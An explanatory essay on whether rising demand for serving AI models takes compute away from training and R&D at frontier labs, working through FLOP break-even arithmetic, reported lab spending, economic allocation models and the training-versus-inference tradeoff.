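# Will growing demand for inference take compute away from training at frontier AI labs?

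## What labs use compute for, and what crowding out would mean

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. Their scarcest resource is compute, the computing power that AI needs. People measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP, or floating-point operations), chips, electrical power or money, depending on the purpose. Labs use compute both to develop new models and to run finished ones for customers. A chip answering a customer's question cannot help train the next model at the same time. Some observers therefore expect growing use of AI to shift compute from development to serving customers. Others expect the two uses to stay similar in size. A third group thinks revenue from customers lets labs buy more compute for development than they could otherwise afford.

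### Training and inference

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine what text it produces from a given input. Training sets those numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word on average) across an enormous collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the algorithm makes the behavior that scored well more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) describes this as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant.

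Inference is running a trained model to produce output, without changing its parameters. Chatbots run inference to write every answer, and AI agents run it at every step of editing a program. Serving compute is the compute a lab uses on inference for customers, whether they pay or not. People who worry that "inference" will displace training usually mean serving compute.

A lab pays for training before release, and the amount doesn't depend on how many people then use the model. Serving costs almost nothing per use, but the lab pays again for every use. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks compute, gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020. Training it took about 3 × 10²³ operations, while one pass through the finished model, enough for a single token, took about 3 × 10¹¹, a trillionth as many. Training also uses far more chips than running a single copy. In a separate essay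 on why labs can train once and deploy many times, Epoch AI notes that developers commonly train a frontier model on tens of thousands of chips, while each running copy needs only a few dozen. As demand grows, the lab starts more copies, and the model itself doesn't limit how many it can run.

### When serving overtakes the final training run

Two rules of thumb give a rough estimate of how much use it takes before serving a model takes more compute than training it did. For a model with N parameters, training takes about 6N operations per token and inference about 2N. Both rules go back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020).

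An appendix to *CWM* (2025), a paper on a model for writing code, explains where the numbers come from. When a token passes forward through a model with N parameters, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Inference needs only this forward pass. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters. The backward pass takes about 4N operations, twice as many as the forward pass, because the computer has to calculate gradients for both the parameters and the inputs to each layer. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token.

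Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, add the two costs up over a model's life. Suppose a lab trains the model on D tokens, and the model later processes U tokens for users, counting both what they send and what it generates. Then:

total operations = 6N × D + 2N × U

Serving a model has used more compute than training it once 2N × U is larger than 6N × D. The N cancels, leaving U > 3D, so the model must process more than three times as many tokens in serving as it trained on, whatever its size.

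DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, is a convenient example because the lab has published its figures. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model has 284 billion parameters but activates only 13 billion of them for each token, so N is 13 billion. DeepSeek pretrained it on 32 trillion tokens.

- Pretraining: 6 × 13 billion × 32 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations.
- Serving one token: 2 × 13 billion = 26 billion operations.
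- Break-even: 2.5 × 10²⁴ ÷ 26 billion ≈ 96 trillion tokens, which is 3 × 32 trillion.

The larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, took almost four times as many operations to pretrain. Its break-even point, 99 trillion tokens, is nearly the same.

At the rates reported on two platforms, V4-Flash would process the 96 trillion tokens needed to reach break-even within about three months. The news site TechNode reported that the model processed 8 trillion tokens on the coding platform OpenCode on 1 August 2026 alone, 5 trillion of them in free trials. At that rate, it would reach break-even in 12 days. On OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to many companies' models, it processed 7.22 trillion tokens in a week, which would take about three months. Neither figure is the model's total use, and some of this traffic may not run on DeepSeek's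 chips, since anyone can download the model and run it.

The picture is similar for Google's models, which are closed. EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* reports Google's count for a model launched on 18 November 2026. By 4 December, the model had processed 100 trillion tokens through the developer interface (API) alone. If Google trained it on 33 trillion tokens or fewer, serving has already passed the threefold mark. A few years ago this took much longer. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* used a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company was generating around 100 billion tokens a day, and training sets of about 10 trillion tokens. On those numbers, break-even takes 300 days, even if every token is credited to a single model. The comparison is loose because Altman's figure covered only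 generated text, but that alone can't explain such a wide gap.

The threefold rule is rough and errs in both directions. Serving a model with a long context takes more compute than 2N suggests. A model's context is all the text it takes into account when it produces the next token, and attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones, needs more operations as the context grows. *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling* (2025) therefore gives the operations per token as 2N plus a term proportional to context length. Kaplan and colleagues dropped that term because most of their models had contexts of only 1,024 tokens. In the standard model shape they used, the extra term equals 2N when the context is twelve times the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token). For a width of 8,000, that means 96,000 tokens, and current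 models accept a million. Engineers have reduced the compute that long contexts require. At a million tokens of context, DeepSeek's V4-Pro needs only 27% as many operations per token as the company's previous model.

Counting operations also leaves out the time a chip spends waiting for its memory. To generate each new token, the chip has to read a stored record of the whole context. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) puts that record at about 360 kilobytes per token of context for Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters. With 100,000 tokens of context, the chip reads 36 gigabytes for every token it produces. By the paper's figures, an Nvidia H100 chip reads 3.3 terabytes a second and costs $2 an hour, so the reading alone costs about $6 per million tokens.

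Reinforcement learning, by contrast, raises the break-even point, because D in the formula covers only pretraining. For the V4 models, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train a separate expert model for each of several domains, such as mathematics and coding, and then trained one model to imitate them all. This training also used compute, so the true break-even point is somewhat above 96 trillion tokens.

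The rule also applies to one model at a time, while a lab serves several. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that Google's API traffic had reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 46 trillion a day. Comparing that total with the training run of any single Google model would be a mistake, because a token from a small model takes a fraction of the compute of a token from a large one.

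### Why final runs are the wrong yardstick

So far "training" has meant the final training run, which produces the released version of a model. Labs also do a great deal of other development work, including running experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, and training models they never release. R&D compute covers both this work and the final runs. A lab's compute therefore divides into final training runs, other R&D, and serving.

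Final runs turn out to be the small part of R&D. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that they took between about 10% and 23% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. This changes the arithmetic a good deal. Take a lab with a single model in service, whose final run is a tenth of its R&D compute. Serving overtakes the final run at three times the training tokens but matches R&D as a whole only at thirty times, which for a model like V4-Flash would be 960 trillion tokens instead of 96 trillion. (Thirty is probably too high. Denain and Wu measured money, and they point out that experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do, so the other R&D contains fewer operations per dollar.)

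The size of a lab's final training runs doesn't reliably show whether inference is crowding out R&D. A lab that runs short of chips can protect its next big training run and cut experiments instead, in which case serving customers would crowd out research without shrinking the final run. Conversely, a smaller final run may only mean that the lab has moved compute into experiments. The labs' own spending categories are also hard to interpret from outside. The press reports Epoch AI used to break down OpenAI's 2024 spending listed "training" and "research" separately, but nobody outside the company knew how it distinguished them, so Epoch combined them into R&D.

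R&D also includes some inference. During reinforcement learning, a model generates outputs, known as rollouts, so that the algorithm can score them and learn from them. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* likewise distinguishes inference for outside users from inference inside a lab's training programme. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a format in which labs could disclose their use of compute. It lists rollouts under "internal inference", along with evaluations and the coding agents that a lab's own staff use, and has other headings for misuse monitoring and idle chips. Even if inference occupies most of a lab's chips, then, customers may not be using most of them.

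News about how the world's chips are used doesn't show how frontier labs divide their own compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so inference could easily account for most of the world total while the frontier labs put most of their own compute into R&D.

### Three senses of crowding out

"Taking compute away from training" can mean at least three things. In the weakest sense, R&D gets a smaller share of the lab's compute, which happens whenever serving grows faster than R&D, even if both grow quickly. In a stronger sense, R&D compute grows, but by less than it would have if fewer people used the models. In the strongest sense, R&D compute falls in absolute terms because serving takes the capacity. A cut made because investors pulled out would not count as crowding out.

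A falling share is compatible with a boom in R&D. The figures below are invented, and the unit could be thousands of chips.

| | Total compute | Serving | R&D | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 60% |
| Year 2 | 300 | 165 | 135 | 45% |
| Year 3 | 900 | 630 | 270 | 30% |

The R&D share halves in two years while R&D compute grows to four and a half times its starting size. Tripling the total each year is plausible. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. R&D compute would shrink only if the total grew much more slowly than the compute used to serve customers. If the invented lab had only 1,000 units in year 4 and customers took 800 of them, R&D would drop from 270 to 200.

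The table doesn't show whether this lab has suffered slowed growth by year 3, because that depends on how much compute it would have put into R&D with fewer customers. Perhaps it would have bought the same 900 units with investors' money and put 400 of them into R&D, rather than 270. In that case, serving customers reduced its R&D by 130 units. But perhaps customers' payments paid for most of the compute, and without them the lab would have had only 200 units in total. In that case, having customers increased its R&D.

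Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different versions of the question. Growth in the number of tokens served is evidence about training's share of compute, but it takes a further argument to show that the amount of training compute will fall. Epoch AI's case for rough parity concerns the ratio between training and inference, which could hold steady while both grew or both shrank. People who stress revenue deny that inference demand will slow the growth of training compute, and they can consistently accept that training's share will fall. Another view is that R&D's share is rising. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, a 2026 podcast interview with Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, includes a discussion of labs shifting compute from inference to R&D. If they are, predictions of a falling share are wrong for now. Inference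 demand could still be slowing the growth of R&D compute, since a lab can move chips to research and still have fewer there than it would with less demand to meet.

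## The case that serving users will displace training

Every use of a model takes compute, so if use grows quickly and each task also takes more compute than before, demand can exceed what a lab's chips can supply. The lab then has to choose between customers and researchers. It has reason to favor customers, because they pay immediately and can leave for a rival, whereas research brings in revenue later, if at all.

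OpenAI has moved compute from research to serving users at least once. In March 2025 its new image generator went viral, and the company didn't have enough chips to meet demand. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* quotes a company video in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described moving "a bunch of compute from research" to customers. Brockman called this "sacrificing the future for the present". The video made the case for buying more compute, so Brockman had a reason to emphasize the sacrifice, and the quoted remarks include no figures.

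### More users, and more compute for each task

Lennart Heim, a policy researcher who co-founded Epoch AI, explains in Scientific American's 2026 interview *What is the AI compute crunch* that if ten times as many people use AI ten times as heavily, serving them takes close to a hundred times the compute.

Martin Alderson, a software engineer, used perhaps 5,000 to 10,000 tokens a day with the first chatbots and estimates that the figure grew about fiftyfold in three years. Better chatbots accounted for roughly a fivefold rise. Most of the rest came from coding agents, which work for long stretches without supervision and are often run several at once.

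Few people use AI this way so far. In Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win*, Brockman put the number of people using agents at 10 to 20 million, against about a billion for ChatGPT. By Alderson's rough calculation, data centers drawing 7.5 gigawatts could serve about 30 million people using a million tokens a day each, or 3% of ChatGPT's users. He assumes the data centers could run about 2 million of Nvidia's GB200 chips, which might produce 500 million tokens a second, or 43 trillion a day, and he allows for spare capacity at busy hours.

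Serving costs can rise more slowly than revenue, though. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times its level a year earlier, while the cost of serving its customers rose only 135%, to $2.4 billion. (A company files an S-1 before listing its shares in the United States.) Revenue is an imperfect measure of use, because prices and products change, but the gap is very wide. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that serving still made up less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill for those six months.

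Labs also have some control over how much compute each task gets. Heim notes that ChatGPT's automatic mode can answer an easy question without long reasoning, and that Anthropic began steering users to a smaller model by default. Epoch AI expects a compute shortage to push everyday users towards smaller, cheaper models and to affect agents that work with long contexts most. A lab short of chips can therefore reduce the compute it uses per customer before it takes any from research.

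### Chips ordered long ahead

A compute shortage forces a lab to choose between serving users and training only if it can't quickly buy more chips. Heim explains why suppliers respond slowly. A chipmaker such as TSMC, which manufactures most advanced AI chips, can't afford to build a factory that then stands partly empty, so it won't expand based on one customer's forecast. Sales of gas turbines, which power many new data centers, had been flat for a decade before AI companies started asking for several times as many.

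Labs are also cautious about buying compute. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a lab could go bankrupt if it bought compute for revenue it expected and that revenue arrived a year late. But a lab that orders for a moderate forecast will run short if demand is higher. In probably the clearest statement of the displacement argument by anyone who runs a lab, Amodei said that the company decides how much compute to buy, demand then determines the split between research and serving users, and if demand is higher than expected, "research gets squeezed".

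Amodei illustrated this with a lab that spends $100 billion a year on compute. Half of it serves customers and brings in $150 billion, and the other half goes to training, so the lab makes a profit of $50 billion. If demand rises to $70 billion of compute and the lab serves all of it at the same prices, revenue rises to $210 billion and profit to $110 billion, while spending on training falls from $50 billion to $30 billion.

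The shortage in this example would not last long at current growth rates. You's estimate of fourfold annual growth means that Anthropic's compute spending doubles every six months. Labs can also rent chips that someone else has already installed. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX, which develops AI models itself, now rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis puts the price of such deals at $25 million to $40 million per megawatt, compared with $10 million to $15 million for compute on ordinary contracts. Brokers quoted in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* suggest that some AI startups ordered too much compute and are now trying to rent out the excess.

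Extra compute is therefore available at short notice, but it costs around two to three times as much. Dylan Patel estimates that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt of serving. At that rate, it could rent chips at $40 million per megawatt to serve a surge of customers and still make money, without taking compute from its researchers. The displacement argument holds only if demand is so high that there are no chips left to rent too, or if prices are so high that renting is no longer profitable.

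### Revenue now, research later

When a lab sells a chip-hour to a customer, it gets the money almost immediately. A chip-hour of research may go into an experiment that fails, and even a successful experiment earns nothing until the lab releases a model that uses the result. Any company would value the income from research less because it is both late and uncertain.

Research with a distant payoff is the most vulnerable to losing compute. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured to that point, over four years, to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems much smarter than people. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it received far less, through a budget that the company reassessed every quarter. The missing compute may well have gone to other researchers instead of customers, but the episode shows that a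 long-term promise of compute offers little protection when the company can revise the allocation each quarter.

Observers disagree about how directly serving users and training compete for compute. Heim, quoted on the newsletter site ChinaTalk, described a continuous internal competition for compute and wondered whether labs ran experiments at night, when fewer people used ChatGPT. A commenter replied that research teams at the top labs get fixed budgets in advance and queue enough experiments to keep their chips busy all the time. If so, heavy ChatGPT use on a given afternoon takes no compute from research, though heavy use over a whole quarter could lead managers to give research less in the next quarterly budget.

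The more serious objection is that labs need much of their research to keep their present income, so its payoff is not distant. The policy writer Dean Ball, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), argues that labs recover a large part of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Amodei made the same point to Dwarkesh Patel, saying that a lab that only served its existing models would fall behind and lose demand. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing as a warning to investors that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI.

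This makes the argument much weaker for work on the next model. A lab that deprived that work of compute to serve more customers would give up perhaps a year of revenue for a few months of higher sales. The argument is stronger for research that would pay off only several models from now, and for additional experiments that are unlikely to change which lab is ahead.

### Customers who can leave

A lab that turns customers away may lose more than the immediate sale. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, and that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. Alderson thinks switching between providers is easy enough to discourage labs from raising prices much. Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI used its capacity as a selling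 point in a memo to investors, telling them that "compute is now a product constraint" and that its lead over Anthropic was widening.

But if every lab is rationing at once, customers who leave one will meet limits at the next. Customers also leave for better models. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow by its standards, and Mowshowitz links this to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with rivals' in practice. Fear of losing customers therefore gives labs a reason to protect research as well as to serve users.

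### The value of the last chip-hour

According to a rule from economics, a lab that wants to earn as much as possible over time should move chips from research to customers as long as the last chip-hour is worth more with customers, and stop when it is worth the same in both uses. A lab might have reason to move chips even if all its research together is worth as much as the company itself, because the thousandth experiment of the month may be worth less than an hour of paid coding.

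In the interview, Amodei argued that the returns to research compute are roughly logarithmic, so each doubling brings about the same gain. He reasoned that raising training from 50% to 70% of a lab's compute would allow a model only 1.4 times larger, and that the extra money might be better spent on serving customers or hiring engineers.

An invented lab shows how the rule works. It has 1,000 megawatts of chips for a year, and customers will pay $50 million for each megawatt the lab uses to serve them. Suppose each doubling of research compute adds about $21 billion to the lab's later income, after a discount for delay and risk. With R megawatts in research:

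value of research = $30 billion × ln R, plus a constant

value of one more megawatt of research = $30 billion ÷ R

(The $21 billion from a doubling is $30 billion × ln 2.) If the lab starts with 800 megawatts in research, the last megawatt is worth $37.5 million in research and $50 million serving customers, so the lab should move it to customers. The lab keeps moving chips until research has 600 megawatts, when the last megawatt is worth $50 million in either use. The cost of the chips doesn't affect the decision, because the lab has to pay for them either way.

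If token prices now rise by half, each megawatt of serving earns $75 million. Research shrinks to 400 megawatts, since $30 billion ÷ 400 is $75 million. Research compute falls by a third in absolute terms, even though research is no less productive than before.

But this assumes that the higher prices will end before the next model goes on sale. If they last, the next model will also earn 50% more, and the value of research will rise by the same proportion. The split then returns to 600 and 400.

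| | Earned per megawatt served | Value of doubling research | Research (MW) | Serving (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $50 million | $21 billion | 600 | 400 |
| Prices up by half, briefly | $75 million | $21 billion | 400 | 600 |
| Prices up by half, lastingly | $75 million | $31 billion | 600 | 400 |
| Prices up by half, value of research doubled | $75 million | $42 billion | 800 | 200 |

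So high token prices displace research only when they raise the value of serving today's model more than the value of having a better one later. A sudden shortage does that, but lasting growth in demand may not. Dylan Patel expects something like the bottom row. He argues that if revenue per megawatt doubles, labs will put a larger share of their chips into building artificial general intelligence, because they expect it to be far more profitable than selling today's tokens.

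The economist Gan finds a similar dependence in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). In the paper's formal model, a lab has a fixed amount of compute, which it can use to serve customers, improve its models' capabilities or study safety. A regulator caps the loss of service that customers may suffer. The best source of extra safety compute depends on how much customers will gain once the capability research is complete. If they will gain a lot, the lab should take the compute from today's customers. If the gain is below a certain threshold, it should take some from capability research as well.

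Real labs depart from the rule in some ways that protect research. A subscriber on a flat monthly fee pays nothing extra for ten times the use, so the lab earns nothing by giving that person more chips. Heim notes that rate limits fall mostly on such plans. Amodei's account leaves less compute for research than the rule does, because customers take what they need and research gets the remainder. A lab that follows the rule will refuse a customer whose payment is worth less than the experiment those chips would otherwise run.

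A lab can also sell its compute to other labs. Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Dylan Patel that a developer slightly behind the frontier will sell chips to the highest bidder if it can't earn as much from them itself, and gave SpaceX as the example. Training may therefore lose compute first at labs that are falling behind, because they can expect to gain the least from another model.

### Shareholders and suppliers

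Going public could make labs less patient. Parekh (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"* that Anthropic filed for its listing in October 2026 and that OpenAI may follow next year. Analysts at the research firm Forrester expect a sharper conflict between the financial progress investors want and Anthropic's plans for innovation (*Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*).

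Dwarkesh Patel gave the example of a publicly traded lab that has 20 gigawatts and wants to raise training from 60% to 70% of its compute. If each gigawatt could earn $100 billion from customers, the lab would be asking shareholders to give up $200 billion of revenue. Dylan Patel replied that the labs' executives and boards would choose to build AGI anyway.

Outside shareholders would find it hard to stop Anthropic's founders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders, and a trust with no financial stake can generally elect most of the board. Outside investors can still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money.

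Payments owed to suppliers may push labs harder toward serving users. Kahn reports that Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud computing and must pay for much of it even if its customers use little. The company states in the filing that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to pay. A lab with bills due on fixed dates has to value this year's revenue above a larger sum in three years. In the invented example, that would lower the $21 billion and move chips to customers. Anthropic's need for revenue isn't pressing yet, since Mowshowitz counts $131 billion that the company has on hand.

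### Who holds the view

Few people defend the strong form of the argument, that serving users will displace training. Heim says labs are "constantly trading off" better products against compute for users, but he doesn't predict that serving users will take priority, and he cites reports that about 60% of the compute was going to R&D. Brockman described a cut in research during one surge in demand. Amodei describes a squeeze caused by a forecasting error, and expects labs to keep spending a large fraction of their compute on training. These accounts suggest that compute for training would grow more slowly or, at worst, decline temporarily.

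Analysts who forecast that inference will displace training usually mean that training's share of compute will fall across the whole industry. ABI Research's *Inside the Fast-Rising AI Inference Market* (2026) forecasts that inference will overtake training by 2033. Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) puts inference at about two thirds of all AI compute already, up from a third in 2023. Estimates that far apart probably rest on different definitions. Dylan Patel calls the view that most compute will go to inference the "standard belief", but he rejects it.

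Alderson suggests that a shortage of memory chips could lead labs to shift effort from better models to cheaper ones until supply recovers. R&D compute could then stay the same while more of it went to research on serving customers.

Hardly anyone predicts that R&D compute will fall for years because customers outbid researchers. The closest thing to such a prediction is a policy proposal. In an example by Dean and Larsen, a lab that chooses to slow down cuts capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers.

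## The case that training and serving will stay similar in size

A model that has had more training can often do the same work with less compute per answer. The displacement argument leaves this out by treating the compute each customer needs as fixed. Epoch AI concludes from this tradeoff that the compute used to train a model and the total compute used to run it until the lab retires it should stay within a factor of ten of each other, and probably closer. If running a model came to take far more compute than training it, the lab could save money by training it more.

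### A coincidence in the token counts

Epoch AI started from its rough estimate that OpenAI, serving 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, would take about 300 days to use as much compute as a training run. It seemed odd that a year of serving and a training run should need such similar amounts of compute. Serving depends on how much people like chatbots and training on how engineers build them, so a ratio of a hundred or a thousand would have been no more surprising.

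The count is rough because Altman's figure was in words, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Generating About 100 Billion Words Per Day*. 100 billion words a day is perhaps 130 billion tokens, which would shorten the 300 days to about 230.

Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX, repeated the exercise in a 2026 lecture on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He guessed that a leading lab serves about 500 million tokens a second, that perhaps a tenth of them come from any one model, and that a model lasts two months before the next version replaces it. That makes roughly 200 trillion tokens served per model. Dwarkesh Patel had heard a rumor that labs now train on 150 trillion. Pope compared the two numbers directly, without the threefold rule, because he estimated that a served token takes about as much chip time as a training token, since chips use less of their capacity when they generate text.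 The match is weak evidence because it rests on guesses and a rumor, so the case depends on the reasoning for why the two numbers would be similar.

### Two ways to reach the same quality

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that the best model for a fixed amount of training compute is one trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and they trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate this. Their rule doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A lab that expects heavy use can reach the same quality with less total compute by training a smaller model on much more text, which is called overtraining. Training then takes more compute, but serving each token takes less.

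Labs have moved a long way in this direction. Pope's guesses imply that frontier models are trained on about 100 times as many tokens as the Chinchilla rule recommends. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) finds that models have been shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the size that rule recommends.

Pruning also makes a model smaller, by deleting the parameters that matter least. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson examined one pruning method in a 2023 report for Epoch AI. The developer deletes the smallest fifth of the parameters, trains the rest again, and repeats. Cutting a model to a tenth of its size this way takes about 4.5 times the original training compute. In distillation, the developer trains a smaller model to imitate the reasoning that a large model writes out.

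A lab can also make up for less training with more inference, by letting the model reason at length before answering or try the same problem many times. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten therefore has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts. Repeated attempts are useful when there is an easy way to identify a correct answer, such as running a program's tests or a proof checker.

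Training and inference can also complement each other. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho et al., 2026) compared small, heavily overtrained models with larger ones that followed the Chinchilla rule, giving both the same training compute and the same inference compute. The inference budget allowed a model with 37 million parameters about 27 attempts at each problem, and a model with 901 million only one. On a set of simple reasoning problems, the small model got at least one attempt right 57.9% of the time, compared with 18.4% for the large one. The result may not fully carry over to frontier models, because all the models tested had fewer than a billion parameters and the best degree of overtraining was somewhat lower after fine-tuning. Still, it suggests that a lab should decide how to train a model only once it knows how people will use it.

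### The cheapest split

Epoch AI's example is a lab that spends 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ operations) on training a model and 100 on running it. Suppose that ten times as much training lets the lab cut inference to a tenth with no loss of quality. The lab then needs 10 for each, and its total falls from 101 to 20. Going further makes things worse again, as the other splits with the same quality show:

| Training (zettaFLOP) | Inference (zettaFLOP) | Total |
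|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 101 |
| 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 5 | 25 |
| 100 | 1 | 101 |

Total cost changes little near an equal split between training and serving. A lab that spends four times as much on one as on the other pays only 25% more than the minimum, so it has a strong financial reason to avoid a ratio of 100 to 1 but little financial reason to aim for exact equality.

The exchange rate need not be one for one. Suppose that raising training compute by β orders of magnitude (factors of ten) lets the lab cut inference compute by α orders of magnitude. Starting from training compute T and inference compute I, the lab can then choose any number t and reach the same quality with:

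training = T × 10^(βt), inference = I × 10^(−αt)

For a very small t, training rises by about 2.3 × βt × T and inference falls by about 2.3 × αt × I, where 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10. If the saving is larger than the extra cost, the lab should train more. If it is smaller, the lab should train less. At the cheapest split the two are equal, so:

βT = αI

training's share = T ÷ (T + I) = α ÷ (α + β)

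With α = β, each use gets half. If one order of magnitude of training saves two of inference, training should get two thirds.

Epoch AI checks the second case with a lab that splits 300 zettaFLOP evenly between training and inference. If the lab raises training by 0.1 orders of magnitude, from 150 to 189, it can cut inference by 0.2 orders of magnitude, from 150 to 95, with no loss of quality. The total falls to about 283, split almost exactly two to one in favor of training. If the lab instead starts with 200 for training and 100 for inference, the same step raises the total to 315, and the reverse step raises it to 317.

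Training would need ten times as much compute as inference only if α were ten times β, and a tenth as much only if α were a tenth of β. The exchange rate also only has to hold near the split the lab has already chosen, not for a model with a thousandth of the training.

### What researchers have measured

Villalobos and Atkinson collected exchange rates from systems that are now old, including DeepMind's programming-contest system AlphaCode and programs that play the board game Hex. They expressed each rate as the largest useful trade, in orders of magnitude. The last column shows the result of applying Epoch AI's rule to their figures.

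| Method | Training compute | Inference compute | Best share for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 1.2 | 0.7 | 37% |
| Pruning | about 1 | about 1 | 50% |
| Searching more moves ahead (Hex) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 50% |
| Repeated attempts, costly to check | 1 | 1.45 | 59% |
| Repeated attempts, cheap to check | 3 | 6 | 67% |

These are averages over each whole trade, but the rule uses the exchange rate at the lab's current position, so the shares are only a guide. The last row is the least reliable because Villalobos and Atkinson had to extrapolate over twice the range of their data.

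The exchange rate also depends on whether the lab is shifting compute from training to inference or the reverse. Their rule of thumb is that saving one order of magnitude on either side requires adding somewhat more than one on the other. This produces a range of acceptable splits instead of a single best one. By the figures in the table, overtraining is worthwhile only if training has less than 37% of the compute, and replacing training with repeated attempts that take substantial resources to check is worthwhile only if training has more than 59%. A lab between those thresholds has no reason to use either method to change its split.

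Ruiloba Portilla's estimate is more recent and covers reasoning models. It comes from a fellowship project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose technical governance team has proposed international limits on training compute, and it doesn't necessarily reflect MIRI's views. The project compared public test results for models with different amounts of training. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with ten times as many operations needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that using one order of magnitude less training compute requires 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute, which implies a training share of 1.4 ÷ 2.4, or 58%. However, the two token counts differ by a factor of 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, which would imply a training share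 of 54%.

Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that tokens are an imperfect measure of compute, because a larger model uses more compute per token. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with ten times the training compute is about 3.2 times larger. If that held here, the better-trained model would save only 0.9 orders of magnitude in operations instead of 1.4, and the best share of compute for training would be 47%. None of these corrections moves that share far from half.

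Scaling up reinforcement learning may replace less inference than scaling up pretraining by the same factor. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times as much inference raised the score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord also cites estimates that using 100 times as much pretraining has the same effect as using about 1,000 times as much inference.

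These figures allow a rough split of compute between pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference. Each should get a share in inverse proportion to the orders of magnitude it needs for the same gain. One order of magnitude more inference gives the same gain as about two thirds of an order of magnitude more pretraining, or two orders more reinforcement learning. Pretraining therefore gets 50% of the compute, reinforcement learning 17% and inference 33%. Pope suggested a third for each, reasoning that when one cost rises as another falls, the total is often lowest where they are equal.

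Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) warns against relying heavily on the o1 charts, which have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis. It also points to a newer reinforcement learning method whose scores rose more than twice as steeply with compute as an older method's. If reinforcement learning now has double the effect that Ord estimated, its share rises to 29% and inference's falls to 29%, so inference stays near a third under either estimate.

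### More users, more training

If the trade-off holds, having more customers gives a lab a reason to train more, because extra training saves compute on every answer. If the lab with 10 zettaFLOP each for training and inference expected four times as much use, keeping the same model would raise inference to 40 and the total to 50. Doubling the training compute would halve the compute per answer, so training and inference would each take 20, for a total of 40. At a one-for-one exchange rate, the amount of training that minimizes total compute grows with the square root of use, so a hundred times as much use calls for ten times the training and a tenth of the compute per answer.

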